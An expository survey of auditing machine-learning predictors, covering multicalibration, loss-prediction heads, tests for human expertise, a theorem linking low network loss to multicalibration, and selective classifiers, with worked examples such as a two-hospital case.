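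| What the auditor sees | What rules out an advantage | What an advantage would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction | Calibration | The prediction is off, on average, for everyone who receives it |
| The prediction and the inputs | Multicalibration | The predictor missed a pattern in its own inputs |
| Also numbers from inside the predictor | Multicalibration on tests that may use those numbers | The predictor computed something useful and did not make full use of it |
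| Also outside information | Multicalibration on tests that may use that information | The predictor lacked a relevant fact, or could not compute it |

An auditor that sees only the prediction can still estimate the predictor's loss better than the predictor does if it has outcomes from a population the developer never studied. Suppose a model predicts 0.8 for some patients at a new hospital, and only 60% of them fall ill. Their average squared loss is 0.28, instead of the 0.16 that the model's probability implies. The auditor can learn this from a table of the average past loss for each predicted value, which gives it an advantage of 0.0144 on those patients. The hospital can correct the error by reading every 0.8 as 0.6.

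*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) applies the same hierarchy to 0-1 loss, for classifiers that may decline to answer. It defines the self-estimate as the average loss among cases with the same output, which it says equals the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$. That is true only if the predictor is calibrated. At the new hospital, the model's probability implies an error rate of 20%, but the actual rate is 40%. If the baseline is the actual rate, an auditor given only the prediction can never improve on it, because the baseline already uses all the information in the prediction.

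### Computation and information

In the two-hospital example, the developer's options for fixing the error depend on whether the model ignored the hospital's name or never received it. If the name is in the patient's record, a better-trained model could learn the pattern, and the gap between the auditor and the predictor is *computational*. If the name is not in the record, the gap is *informational*. Patients from A and B can then have identical records, and 0.8 is the best prediction for a mixture of people whose true rates are 0.9 and 0.7. A model that predicts 0.8 for them passes every test built from its inputs, however complex, but still fails the test on the hospital's name by 0.1.

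Let $i$ be the predictor's inputs and $e$ the auditor's extra feature. If $e$ can be computed from $i$, then $\mathbb{E}[y\mid i,e]=\mathbb{E}[y\mid i]$, and a perfect predictor on $i$ leaves the auditor nothing to find. If the two expectations differ, no predictor that sees only $i$ can pass every test that uses $e$. A larger model trained on the same inputs may therefore close a computational gap but not an informational one.

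Numbers from inside the predictor are functions of its inputs, so they can't add information, but they can greatly reduce the computation the auditor needs. Suppose the predictor receives only an X-ray image, and hospital A's scanner leaves a faint texture that takes many layers to detect. A small decision tree that works on the pixels would be very unlikely to find it. But if the predictor already computes the texture, perhaps to correct for differences in contrast, one of its inner layers may contain a number that separates the two hospitals. A tree that receives this number along with the prediction can find the error pattern with a few splits.

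Internal representations matter most when the auditor is weaker than the predictor. As Gollakota and colleagues point out, an auditor much more complex than the predictor could recompute them from the inputs. The benefit of seeing them therefore shrinks as the auditor's computing power grows. A weak auditor can't recompute them, and neither can a hospital that receives only final probabilities from a provider's server. The hospital has to rely on the inputs and whatever else it knows.

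An auditor can also have access to more than the predictor's inner layers. Gollakota and colleagues compare their hierarchy with a standard that Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2021, which lets a test inspect the predictor's full code and run it on other cases. Such a test could check whether the prediction changes when the scanner's texture is removed from the image.

Outside representations do not always add new information. Gollakota and colleagues mention auditing an image model with encodings from CLIP, a separate model trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP's encoding is a function of the image, so in principle the audited model could have computed it. The auditor benefits from computation that someone else has already done using other data. A doctor's bedside observations do add information, because they cannot be computed from the X-ray.

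An auditor's advantage alone doesn't show whether the gap behind it is computational or informational. If a larger model trained on the same inputs removes the pattern in the errors, the gap was computational. If the pattern survives, the gap may be informational, or the larger model may still be too small. Gollakota and colleagues tested only auditors with access to the prediction and the inputs, so their experiments support the theory for that kind of access but don't test the role of representations.

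### Models that predict their own loss

Some networks have a built-in auditor. Their last few layers feed two small *heads*, one that makes the prediction and one that estimates its loss. Gollakota and colleagues trace this design to a 2019 paper by Yoo and Kweon. A well-known later example is Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects in images and estimates how closely each outline overlaps the true one. A loss head is a weak auditor because it does little computation itself, but it has access to nearly everything the network has computed.

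For a classifier, the theorem implies that at the end of training, either the loss head is hardly better than the self-estimate, or it reveals a systematic error in the main prediction that can be used to improve it. Gollakota and colleagues say that the first case should hold for a well-trained model.

It may seem odd that a loss head could find anything, because the prediction head has trained on the same numbers. Let $r_1, r_2, \dots$ be the numbers in the last layer, and let the prediction be a logistic function of a weighted sum of them, plus a constant. The derivative of the average logarithmic loss with respect to the weight on $r_j$ is

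$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p-y)\,r_j\big].$$

If training reaches the minimum, this is zero for every $j$, so the predictor passes every test on its training data that is a weighted sum of the last layer's numbers. But a loss head gives different tests, because in the theorem its output is multiplied by the slope, which is $1-2p$ for squared loss.

In a variant of the two-hospital example, the last layer contains information about the loss that the prediction head does not use. Where the model predicts 0.8 and 0.2, the true rates are 0.9 and 0.1 at hospital A, and 0.7 and 0.3 at hospital B, so the model is underconfident at A and overconfident at B. The last layer contains only the log-odds of the prediction and a number $r$ that is 1 at A and −1 at B. The residuals average zero at each hospital and the model is calibrated overall, so the prediction head is already at its minimum with no weight on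 $r$. But the expected squared loss is 0.10 for every patient at A and 0.22 for every patient at B, while the self-estimate is 0.16 everywhere. A loss head that computes $0.16-0.06r$ has an advantage of 0.0036.

Further training of the same prediction head would not help here. The head needs another input, the product of $r$ and the log-odds, to be more confident at A than at B. With this input, it could reach the true rates and lower its squared loss from 0.16 to 0.15. So when a loss head has an advantage, the main prediction can be improved, but the improvement may require a richer head.

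Gollakota and colleagues add that loss heads can still be useful despite their result. During training, a loss head may reveal complicated regions where the predictor fails multicalibration, and it may influence the layers that both heads share. They compare this with generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates fake images and another learns to detect them. The detector helps the generator improve, even though training ideally ends with the detector unable to tell real images from fake ones. The argument also assumes a classifier that outputs probabilities. A model that draws outlines may have no self-estimate for its loss head to duplicate.

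Because of blind spots, a loss head that adds little is only weak evidence that the predictions are good.

### Experts who are less accurate than the model

Human experts are the most natural source of outside information. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) use a simple model to show how an expert can forecast badly and still have useful information that the algorithm lacks. The outcome is a number, $Y = X + U + \text{noise}$. The algorithm sees only $X$. The expert sees both $X$ and $U$ but uses them crudely, reporting the sign of $X$ plus the sign of $U$, with some inconsistency.

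Suppose $X$ and $U$ are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviations of 3 and 1. Excluding noise in the outcome, the algorithm's best forecast has a mean squared error of 1, and the expert's is at least 5.6. But anyone who knows $X$ can subtract its sign from a consistent expert's report to recover the sign of $U$, which reduces the error to about 0.36. An expert who reports only the sign of $X$ would also be less accurate than the algorithm, but would add no information to it. So we can't tell which expert is worth consulting by comparing each one's accuracy with the algorithm's.

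Alur and colleagues propose a test of whether an expert uses information missing from the recorded features. The test pairs patients whose recorded features are nearly identical, then tosses a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the expert's two forecasts. Repeating this many times produces a set of artificial datasets. If the expert uses only the recorded features, the real forecasts should do about as well as the swapped ones. If the real forecasts have a lower loss than almost all the swapped versions, the expert probably knows something that is not in the record.

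The test requires closely matched pairs, though it does not require a model of how the expert thinks. Suppose small differences within a pair make the actual arrangement of the two forecasts 51% likely instead of 50%. With twenty such pairs, the paper's bound on the chance of a false alarm rises by about 18 percentage points. The test also gives a single result for all patients and does not identify which patients the expert helps.

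The method that Alur and colleagues published in 2024 addresses this by replacing nearly identical patients with patients whom no model in a chosen class $F$ can tell apart. A subset $S$ of the inputs is *indistinguishable* up to $\alpha$ if, for every $f$ in $F$,

$$\big|\,\text{Cov}(f(X),\,Y \mid X\in S)\,\big|\le\alpha.$$

In other words, each model's output has at most a slight linear relation to the outcome within the subset. Suppose we divide all inputs into such subsets and predict each subset's average outcome for everyone in it. The covariance is then the average of $f$ times the residual, so the condition amounts to multicalibration within each subset.

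The expert's forecast $\hat Y$, a number between 0 and 1, comes in at this point. Within each subset $k$, the method fits a straight line that predicts the outcome from the expert's forecast, and the main theorem compares this line with any model in the class:

$$\mathbb{E}_k\big[(Y-\gamma_k-\beta_k\hat Y)^2\big]+4\,\text{Cov}_k(Y,\hat Y)^2\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_k\big[(Y-f(X))^2\big]+2\alpha.$$

The proof compares the models in $F$, and a line fitted to the expert's forecasts $\hat Y$, with always predicting the subset's average outcome. Because the subset is indistinguishable, no model in $F$ can reduce the squared error of that constant prediction by more than $2\alpha$. The fitted line reduces it by the squared covariance of forecast and outcome, divided by the variance of $\hat Y$. The forecasts lie between 0 and 1, so their variance is at most one quarter and the reduction is at least four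 times the squared covariance.

We can check the theorem on the patients with a prediction of 0.8 in the original two-hospital example. Suppose the "expert" predicts 1 for hospital A and 0 for hospital B. The covariance with the outcome is 0.05, so the theorem guarantees an improvement of 0.01, which is the difference between the predictor's loss of 0.16 and the best possible loss of 0.15. If the subset were indistinguishable only up to $\alpha=0.005$, the $2\alpha$ term would reduce the guaranteed improvement to zero.

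A further theorem uses the same covariance to test for expertise when the models in $F$ answer only yes or no. If some model in $F$ accounts for everything the expert's forecast reveals about the outcome within a subset, the covariance there can't exceed $\sqrt{\alpha/2}$. A larger covariance therefore means that no model in $F$ captures all of that information.

The choice of $F$ determines what such a proof shows. If $F$ contains only a few existing models, the gap may be computational, with the expert just better at reading the same inputs. Alur and colleagues note that $F$ could instead contain every function that someone with limited powers of reasoning could compute. If the expert still improved on the predictions, they would need to have information from outside the record.

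### Collapsed lungs and escape rooms

In the first experiment, $F$ consisted of eight leading models from a public competition in reading chest X-rays, trained on 224,316 images from 65,240 patients. Eight radiologists labeled another 500 X-rays. The experiment treated the majority view of five of them as the truth and tested the other three as the experts. For atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung, the radiologists and the models did about equally well over all 500 images. Alur and colleagues then grouped X-rays that received similar sets of answers from the eight models. In one group of 148 patients (29.6%), every model predicted atelectasis for every patient.

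Within that group, the models could not separate the sick from the healthy, but the radiologists could to some extent. The first radiologist correctly identified 84.0% of the sick and 42.9% of the healthy, the second 72.6% and 47.6%, and the third 93.4% and 19.0%. These percentages fit a group of 106 sick and 42 healthy patients. On those numbers, the radiologists were right about 107, 97 and 107 patients and the models about 106, so the radiologists gained almost nothing in total correct answers.

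The radiologists' answers were still informative. Dividing the group by the first radiologist's answers, as the method prescribes, lowers the squared error from 0.203 for a constant prediction to 0.187. An auditor with the same answers would have an advantage of about 0.003 over the self-estimate of a model that predicted 0.72 for the whole group. Both figures are slightly optimistic because they come from the same patients used for the fit.

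The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so this experiment doesn't test the value of outside information. It shows a computational gap between three people and eight particular models. That gap may be smaller than it looks, because the ground-truth labels came from other radiologists reading the same images, who may share habits of judgment with the three tested. The grouping also used only the models' yes-or-no answers, and finer-grained scores might have separated some of the 148 patients. For two other conditions, at least two radiologists again did better than the models on a sizable minority of patients. Results for the remaining two conditions looked similar, but the sample was too small to be sure.

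A second experiment came closer to testing outside information. People guessed from a photograph whether a group had succeeded at an escape-room puzzle. The algorithms received only 33 features of the photograph, such as the number of people and whether they were smiling. This time $F$ contained all regression trees up to five questions deep. There are infinitely many such trees, so Alur and colleagues used boosting to build a predictor that none of them should be able to improve much, then grouped the photographs by its predictions.

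The predictor was right on 72.2% of new photographs, and the best group of people on 67.3%. People's guesses still tracked the outcome in each of the three subsets that contained any photographs, even when they had seen no examples beforehand. People had information that the predictor lacked, because they saw the whole photograph and the predictor used only 33 features of it. A network that received the photograph itself might have extracted the same information.

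### The emergency room

Physicians can examine a patient directly, so the emergency room is a better place to look for information that the predictor lacks. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) studies 3,617 patients who came to one of three hospitals with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. A standard risk score, from 0 to 23, combines nine facts such as blood pressure and hemoglobin. The physician decides whether to admit the patient, and the study treats admission as a prediction that the patient will need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or come back to the hospital after being sent home.

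Physicians admitted 86% of the patients, although only about 42% had one of these outcomes. Counted as predictions, their decisions were 55% accurate. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 7 was 79% accurate, but it caught only 73% of the serious cases, while the physicians caught 99%. Much of the physicians' apparent inaccuracy therefore comes from caution, which makes sense when a missed case can be fatal.

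The most direct test for outside information would compare patients whose nine facts are identical. The 2,893 patients in the training sample formed 669 such groups, most with only a handful of people. Alur and colleagues therefore grouped patients whom trees up to three questions deep could not tell apart, which left seven subsets. Among the 724 patients outside the training sample, physicians' decisions still tracked the outcome within these subsets. This suggests that the physicians picked up on something the trees missed, but the trees were small, and a larger model might have found part of the same pattern in the nine facts.

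Admission itself may also affect the outcome, because a patient already in the hospital may be more likely to receive urgent treatment. Admission would then correlate with the outcome even if the physician had no special insight. Alur and colleagues argue that the hospitals' division of labor reduces this problem, since a specialist, not the emergency physician, usually decides on the treatment. The records also show whether patients who were sent home returned.

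Adding the physicians' decisions lowered the mean squared error on the 724 patients from 0.1442 to 0.1362, but the difference was not statistically significant. A yes-or-no decision that is "yes" for 86% of patients gives little information about most of them, even if the physician's underlying judgment is good. Physicians admitted everyone in the highest-risk subset, so their decisions contained no information there.

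The subsets can still help to decide which patients a physician needs to see. For each of the seven, a hospital could admit everyone, discharge everyone, or leave the decision to the physician, which gives 2,187 policies. One policy left only a single subset to the physician and automated 86% of decisions. It reduced the share of patients without a serious outcome who were admitted from 77.0% to 53.6%, but it caught only 97.4% of serious cases, below the 99% minimum in clinical guidelines. A more cautious policy automated only the highest-risk subset, 7.6% of decisions, and matched the physicians exactly because they had admitted all of those patients.

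## Do larger trained networks leave anything for smaller auditors to find?

The emergency physicians could examine their patients, so they had facts that were missing from the record. An auditor with the same inputs as the predictor can gain only from patterns that training left unused. Ordinary training lowers a network's average loss without searching for such patterns, and a low average can hide a consistent error about one group. However, *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves that a network with nearly the lowest squared loss possible for its size passes all tests for such errors that a much smaller network can compute. This holds for all but a limited number of network sizes.

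Earlier proofs that low loss implies multicalibration covered only predictors close to the true probabilities. The claim is false for simple families of predictors. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, may be miscalibrated even at the lowest loss the family allows. Correcting the miscalibration would lower the loss further, but the corrected predictor would no longer be a logistic regression. Neural networks differ because applying a correction that a small network can compute produces another, slightly larger neural network.

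### The theorem and its proof

In this theorem, each node of a network takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. The nodes may connect in any pattern, and a network's size is its number of nodes. The tests are networks with $k$ nodes that take the case and the prediction as inputs and return a number from −1 to 1.

Let $L(p)$ be the squared loss of a predictor $p$, and let $\text{OPT}_n$ be the lowest loss that networks of size $n$ can reach. Choose a test size $k$ and a tolerance $\alpha>0$. Then for all but at most $(k+2)/\alpha$ sizes $n$, every network of size $n$ with $L(p)\le\text{OPT}_n+\varepsilon$ has a multicalibration error of at most

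$$\sqrt{\alpha+\varepsilon}$$

on the tests of size $k$.

The proof begins with the small corrective step from the proof of the loss-prediction theorem, this time applied to the prediction itself. Suppose $p$ fails a test $c$ by $\beta$, so that the average of $c\cdot(y-p)$ is $\beta$. Add $\beta c$ to the prediction and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1. Expanding the square gives

$$L(p+\beta c)=L(p)-2\beta^2+\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}[c^2]\le L(p)-\beta^2,$$

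and clipping can only lower the loss further. For the hundred patients with a prediction of 0.3, the test that weights older patients by 1 and younger ones by −1 fails by 0.1. The correction moves the predictions to 0.4 and 0.2 and lowers the squared loss from 0.21 to 0.20.

The corrected predictor is itself a network, with $n$ nodes to compute $p$, $k$ to compute the test, and two to clip the sum. So if a network of size $n$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the best for its size and fails a $k$-node test by more than $\sqrt{\alpha+\varepsilon}$, then $\text{OPT}_{n+k+2}$ is lower than $\text{OPT}_n$ by more than $\alpha$.

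The best loss lies between 0 and 1, and it never rises with size because a larger network can copy a smaller one. So along the sequence of sizes $n$, $n+(k+2)$, $n+2(k+2)$ and so on, the loss can fall by more than $\alpha$ from one size to the next at most $1/\alpha$ times. Every size belongs to one of $k+2$ such sequences, so there are at most $(k+2)/\alpha$ exceptions, meaning sizes $n$ where the loss falls by more than $\alpha$ between $n$ and $n+(k+2)$.

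This count is higher than necessary because it allows the loss to fall from 1 to 0. Any network with at least one node can answer 0.5 for everyone, which gives a loss of 0.25, and no network can have a lower loss than the true probabilities. Their loss is 0.15 in the two-hospital example, so the loss can fall by at most 0.10, and only about a tenth as many sizes can be exceptions.

The theorem does not identify the exceptional sizes, and they may be large. For example, if no network with fewer than 50 million nodes can learn some part of a task, the best loss may fall sharply at about that size. Błasiok and colleagues suggest treating the choice of size as partly random. If there are a million exceptions and a developer picks a size at random from the first 100 million, the chance of picking an exception is at most 1%.

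### Can the exceptions be avoided?

The proof uses only one property of networks, that adding a small correction to one produces a slightly larger one. Other families of predictors have this property too, including decision trees and *juntas*, which are functions that depend on a limited number of the inputs. The same argument shows that juntas reading $n$ inputs pass all tests that read $k$ inputs, with at most $k/\alpha$ exceptional values of $n$. (These tests do not receive the prediction.)

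For juntas the number of exceptions cannot be much smaller. Suppose 101 people each vote yes or no by tossing a fair coin, and the majority's choice is the outcome. A predictor that reads 100 of the votes has no information about the last one, which decides the outcome whenever the others tie, about 8% of the time. Even the best such predictor therefore fails by 0.04 on a test that weights cases by 1 or −1 according to the unread vote, and a predictor that reads fewer votes fails such a test by the same amount. With $\alpha=0.001$ the theorem allows up to 1,000 exceptions, and in this example 101 occur, one for each number of votes read from 0 to 100. For every $k$ and every $\alpha$ up to about 0.025, the general lower bound is $k/(6\pi^2\alpha)$ exceptions, about a sixtieth of the upper limit.

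Neural networks may do better than this. Two nodes can compute the majority of 101 votes exactly, since a node can add up all the votes at once. Błasiok and colleagues say that any stronger result for networks would have to use properties of networks that their proof doesn't.

A developer can also remove the exceptions by paying for size. Instead of fixing $n$, the developer chooses the network, of any size, that minimizes

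$$L(p)+\frac{\alpha n}{k+2}.$$

If this network failed a test by more than $\sqrt{\alpha}$, adding the correction would raise the penalty by $\alpha$ for the $k+2$ extra nodes but lower the loss by more than $\alpha$, so the network would not have minimized their sum. The result therefore holds without exception, and the chosen network has at most $(k+2)/\alpha$ nodes. Błasiok and colleagues interpret the penalty as the economic cost of running a larger network.

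### How much is left for a loss predictor

Combining this theorem with the bounds on loss prediction gives a limit on a small auditor's advantage over a large network. The papers do not combine them, so the arithmetic below is not a published result. For tests of size $k=98$, a tolerance $\alpha=0.0001$ and a network trained so well that $\varepsilon$ is nearly zero, up to 100/0.0001 = 1,000,000 network sizes are exceptions. At every other size, the multicalibration error is at most 0.01 and the advantage is at most twice that, or 0.02. This limit is too loose to be useful because it does not exclude the 0.0036 advantage available in the two-hospital example.

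A more direct argument gives a much lower limit. Suppose a loss predictor $f$ has advantage $a$, and let $\delta=f-H(p)$ as before. The test that it generates is $c=\delta H'(p)$. Adding the whole of $c$ to the prediction, without scaling it down, changes the squared loss by

$$L(p)-L(p+c)=2\,\mathbb{E}[c\,(y-p)]-\mathbb{E}[c^2]=a+\mathbb{E}[\delta^2]-\mathbb{E}[\delta^2H'(p)^2]\ge a.$$

The middle step uses the earlier expansion $a=2\,\mathbb{E}[c(y-p)]-\mathbb{E}[\delta^2]$, and the last step holds because the slope's absolute value is at most 1. So this correction lowers the squared loss by at least the advantage, using only $k+2$ extra nodes. Outside the exceptional sizes, that reduction cannot exceed $\alpha+\varepsilon$, so the advantage cannot either. With the same numbers, the limit is 0.0001, which does exclude 0.0036.

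Both limits apply only if the test $c$ fits in a network of size $k$, which is a stronger requirement than fitting the loss predictor. For squared loss, the test is $(f-p(1-p))(1-2p)$. Networks of this kind compute functions made of flat pieces and cannot multiply two varying numbers exactly, so they can only approximate the test. The test generated by a 98-node auditor may therefore need many more than 98 nodes, and $k$ must be large enough to include them.

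In the two-hospital example, the test multiplies the loss predictor's departure from the self-estimate by the slope. The result is 0.036 at hospital A and −0.036 at hospital B, whatever the prediction, and one node can compute it. If the hospital's name is among the network's inputs, three more nodes would lower the loss from 0.16 to 0.15. A network with the best loss for its size could therefore have this error at no more than about thirty sizes. Sizes three nodes apart form three sequences, and in each the loss can fall by 0.01 at most ten times between 0.25 and 0.15. If the name is not among the inputs, the gap comes from information the network lacks, and the theorem does not cover it.

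### The best network and a trained one

The theorem concerns what networks can represent. It does not show that training finds a network with nearly the best loss. Błasiok and colleagues call their setting highly unrealistic because it assumes unlimited data and computing power. They also note that they don't explain how to choose $k$ and that the predictor must be much larger than the auditors it is supposed to withstand.

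In practice, $\varepsilon$ matters most, but developers can't measure it because they don't know the lowest loss a network of that size can reach. The strong predictor in the two-hospital example has a loss of 0.16, and the lowest possible loss is 0.15. If a network of the same size could have reached 0.15, then $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and the theorem allows a multicalibration error of about 0.1. The predictor's error on the hospital test is exactly 0.1, so a network only slightly worse than the best can have a consistent error as large as the theorem allows.

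Błasiok and colleagues offer a heuristic argument that real training should come close to multicalibration. When a network goes through its data only once, as most large language models do, each example is new to it, so training directly reduces the loss over the whole population. If such training runs long enough to approach the minimum, most of the resulting networks should be multicalibrated. The researchers knew of no experiment that had measured multicalibration in large networks trained on massive datasets.

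They also warn that a low loss does not guarantee fairness. It does not protect a group that nobody can identify from the inputs, and it protects small groups less than large ones. They tell developers that correcting predictions that are consistently off for a group also lowers the loss, so checking for such groups does not conflict with the developers' usual goal.

Training data can also be too scarce for a flexible model to approach its best loss on every group. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, simulated a numerical outcome that depended on five continuous variables, gender and ethnicity, and compared a linear model with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Over fifty repetitions, the random forest often had lower overall error but could have larger bias within the gender and ethnicity groups. When gender and ethnicity are inputs, fitting the linear model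 makes its training residuals average to zero within each of those groups. Its bias on the groups grew when Ye and Li left those inputs out. A more accurate model can therefore fail a simple group test that a cruder model passes. This is consistent with the theorem because a random forest trained in the usual way does not minimize loss over a family that includes group corrections.

### Measurements on tabular data

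Gollakota and colleagues tested the link between multicalibration and loss prediction on two public datasets, one on credit-card default and one on a bank's marketing campaign. They defined 13 subgroups in the first and 15 in the second by combining features such as occupation, education and gender. Their base predictors were naive Bayes, support vector machines, random forests, logistic regression, decision trees and a neural network with three hidden layers. To predict each base predictor's squared loss from the original inputs and its prediction, they used a decision tree, XGBoost (a widely used method that adds up many small trees), support vector regression and another network with three hidden layers.

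A base model's multicalibration error is defined here as its largest calibration error within any subgroup. For all four kinds of loss predictor, the advantage rose with this error. The neural-network loss predictor's results were also broken down by subgroup. Against the base models with poor overall calibration (the decision tree, the support vector machine and naive Bayes), it had a larger advantage on the subgroups with larger calibration errors. Against the logistic regression, random forest and neural-network base models, its advantage was negligible, even within single subgroups.

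On these data, a network could not usefully predict the errors of another network with the same number of hidden layers. But this is only weak evidence that the base network's size explains the result, because the errors of logistic regression, a far simpler model, were just as hard to predict. The inputs probably contained little useful information that a weighted sum could not capture.

The experiment also supports the theory less directly than it may seem. The theorem's multicalibration error is an average over all cases and covers the tests that the loss predictor generates, while the plotted error is the worst calibration error within 13 or 15 fixed subgroups, without regard to their size. The models that were easy to audit were also miscalibrated overall, and an auditor needs no features beyond the prediction to exploit that. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the advantage came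 from subgroup patterns. (Gollakota and colleagues first list decision trees among the models that are usually well calibrated, but their own results put them with the poorly calibrated ones.)

Whether a trained model needs repair depends on what the developer must give up to repair it. A repair procedure needs data with known outcomes that the model didn't train on, so the developer must hold back some of the training set. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) studied this tradeoff in *When is multicalibration post-processing necessary?* According to *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026), the 2024 study found that on some benchmark tasks, methods that aim only at ordinary calibration, such as isotonic regression, gave better multicalibration than holding back data for an explicit repair. Isotonic regression replaces each prediction with a corrected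 value that depends only on that prediction and never reverses the order of two predictions.

A repair can require a lot of held-out data. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon put the number of cases that the standard repair procedures need at about $1/\varepsilon^4$ or more to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ under a strict definition of multicalibration, ignoring constants, and the best achievable rate at about $1/\varepsilon^3$. For an error of 0.01, that is 100 million cases and one million. Part of the data requirement comes from rounding the predictions into bins and repairing each bin at every step, because each bin must then contain enough cases. Newer methods avoid the repeated rounding by giving the previous round's prediction to the next round as an extra input. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon show that these methods still need one final rounding, and that they shift the data requirement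 to the richness of the models that make the corrections rather than removing it.

Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, found that isotonic regression removes much, but not all, of the subgroup error. They used a census survey to predict whether a California household had a tablet computer. Their measure sorts the cases by prediction, adds up the residuals, and takes the largest total over any range of predictions. They computed it for all households and for up to 1,000 subgroups, created by repeatedly splitting the households on randomly chosen features. They compared each result with the random variation expected in a group of that size.

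The next table gives their results for LightGBM, another method based on many small trees, converted into standard deviations. A perfectly calibrated model would average about 1.6 for a single group.

| Data | Group | Before isotonic regression | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange County, 10,680 households | Everyone | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| Orange County, 10,680 households | Worst subgroup | 7.2 | 4.5 |
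| All of California, 134,094 households | Everyone | 18.2 | 1.3 |
| All of California, 134,094 households | Worst subgroup | 18.2 | 6.1 |

After the repair, the model was as well calibrated overall in both datasets as a perfect model would appear to be. In Orange County, the worst subgroup was still 4.5 standard deviations off, which might be chance. If the model were perfect, the normal approximation gives about a 1 in 40 chance that at least one of 1,000 subgroups would look that bad, and the approximation is rough for subgroups as small as ten households. The program also found this subgroup partly by splitting on sets of survey weights that exist only to measure sampling noise. For California as a whole, the result was 6.1 standard deviations from zero, which chance does not plausibly explain.

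The remaining error is modest, though. The size of the witness is a subgroup's error multiplied by its share of all households, and for California this is at most about 0.017, however large the subgroup is. The model was small, with ten trees at most three questions deep, so a larger model might have left less error. The results show that a model can look perfectly calibrated overall and still leave a pattern that an auditor with the features can detect.

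Guy and colleagues also show that noise can easily mislead an auditor. The largest subgroup error, unadjusted for subgroup size, rose from 0.41 before isotonic regression to 0.53 after it, as if the repair had made the model worse. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have had an average error of about 0.2 on the subgroups that produced these figures. The unadjusted maximum mostly picks out the smallest subgroups, where a few unexpected outcomes can change the error a lot. They repeated the comparison for 72 combinations of data, model and repair method and concluded that the unadjusted measure was useless. An auditor who searches many subgroups should therefore confirm the worst one on new data or divide each error by its standard deviation.

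### When a classifier may decline to answer

Loss estimates can also help a *selective classifier*, which answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. Its *coverage* is the fraction of cases it answers. Lowering coverage should raise accuracy if the confidence ranks the cases correctly. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* divides the shortfall from a perfect ranking into several parts, such as randomness in the outcomes, limits of the model, and *ranking error*, which is the accuracy lost at a given coverage because the classifier answered the wrong cases.

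In the two-hospital example, the predictor is 80% confident about every patient, so it can't rank them. If it answers a random half, it is right 80% of the time. An auditor given each patient's hospital can pick the half on which the predictor is right 90% of the time, so the ranking error at 50% coverage is 0.1.

Recalibration does not help here, because the predictor is already calibrated. More generally, a correction that keeps the order of the confidence scores cannot change which cases the classifier answers at a given coverage. The paper shows this for isotonic regression. It also explains that *temperature scaling*, which divides a network's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, can change the order only slightly when there are many classes. Better selection requires new information about individual cases, such as an auditor's loss estimates.

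The paper claims that the ranking error at any coverage is at most $\sqrt{2\,\text{Adv}}$, where Adv is the largest advantage that a loss predictor can have for 0-1 loss. For the two hospitals, Adv is 0.01, so the limit is 0.14, and the actual ranking error is 0.1. But the claim fails at low coverage. Suppose a classifier is 80% confident about every case, but is always right on 2% of cases and right on 79.6% of the others. A user who wants answers for only 2% of cases could have perfect accuracy but gets 80%, so the ranking error is 0.2. The largest advantage is only about 0.0008, so the claimed limit is 0.04.

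The mistake is that the proof drops a factor of $1/c$, where $c$ is the coverage. A corrected limit is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,\text{Adv}}{c}}.$$

To see why, let $s$ be the classifier's confidence on a case and $\eta$ the true chance that it is right. The classifier answers the cases with the highest $s$, so replacing them with the cases most likely to be right can't raise the average of $s$. Any gain in accuracy must come from the difference $\eta-s$, and the average square of that difference is the largest advantage an auditor with every input can have. The replacement affects at most a fraction $2c$ of cases, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the result. In the example the corrected limit is 0.29. The ranking error can therefore be large for a user who needs answers for only a few cases, even when the auditor's advantage over all cases is small.

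The paper also reports an experiment with a small auditor and a larger network. The base model was ResNet-18, an image classifier with eighteen layers, trained on 80% of the training images. The auditor was a network with two hidden layers. It received the 512 numbers from the last layer before the classifier's output and trained on the other 20% of the images to predict whether the classifier's answer was wrong. The researchers compared four versions of the classifier on three image datasets:

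| Dataset | Ordinary training | Temperature scaling | Self-adaptive training | Average of five networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Large | Large | Near zero | Near zero |
| StanfordCars (196 classes) | Large | Large | Some | Near zero |

The entries show how much the auditor's advantage on test images grew during the classifier's training. Self-adaptive training adds an extra class for declining to answer and revises the labels of uncertain images during training. With ordinary training, a small auditor's advantage grew on the two harder datasets, even after temperature scaling. The classifier's last layer therefore contained information about its mistakes that its confidence did not reflect. Averaging five separately trained networks left almost nothing new for the auditor to learn, but took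 five times as much computing.

These results measure how much the auditor's advantage grew after the first pass through the data, not how large it was. Growth would also be near zero if the advantage was large from the start and stayed the same, so growth alone is not enough to support the paper's conclusion that such classifiers are nearly as good as a perfect ranking. A small advantage would show only that this auditor could not find a better ranking in the features it received, and a better one might still exist.

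All of these results, and the theorem about network size, assume that the auditor's cases come from the same population as the classifier's training data. A network with the best loss on one population may be far from the best on another. To test selective classifiers on different populations, researchers gave them images with artificial corruptions, and tissue slides for cancer detection from a hospital system that was not in the training data. As the corruptions became more severe, accuracy at each level of coverage fell further below that of a perfect ranking. Accuracy was also below that of a perfect ranking on the slides from the new hospital system. The classifiers were often confident when they were wrong. A small auditor with local outcomes has the most to find in such cases, however thoroughly the developer trained the original network.

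## Can smaller language models tell when larger ones are wrong?

The auditors discussed so far worked on tables and images, where there are only a few possible answers. Language models write open-ended answers, and a large one may have learned facts and methods that a small one has not, so it is less obvious that a small model could find a large one's mistakes. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test this on questions with known answers.

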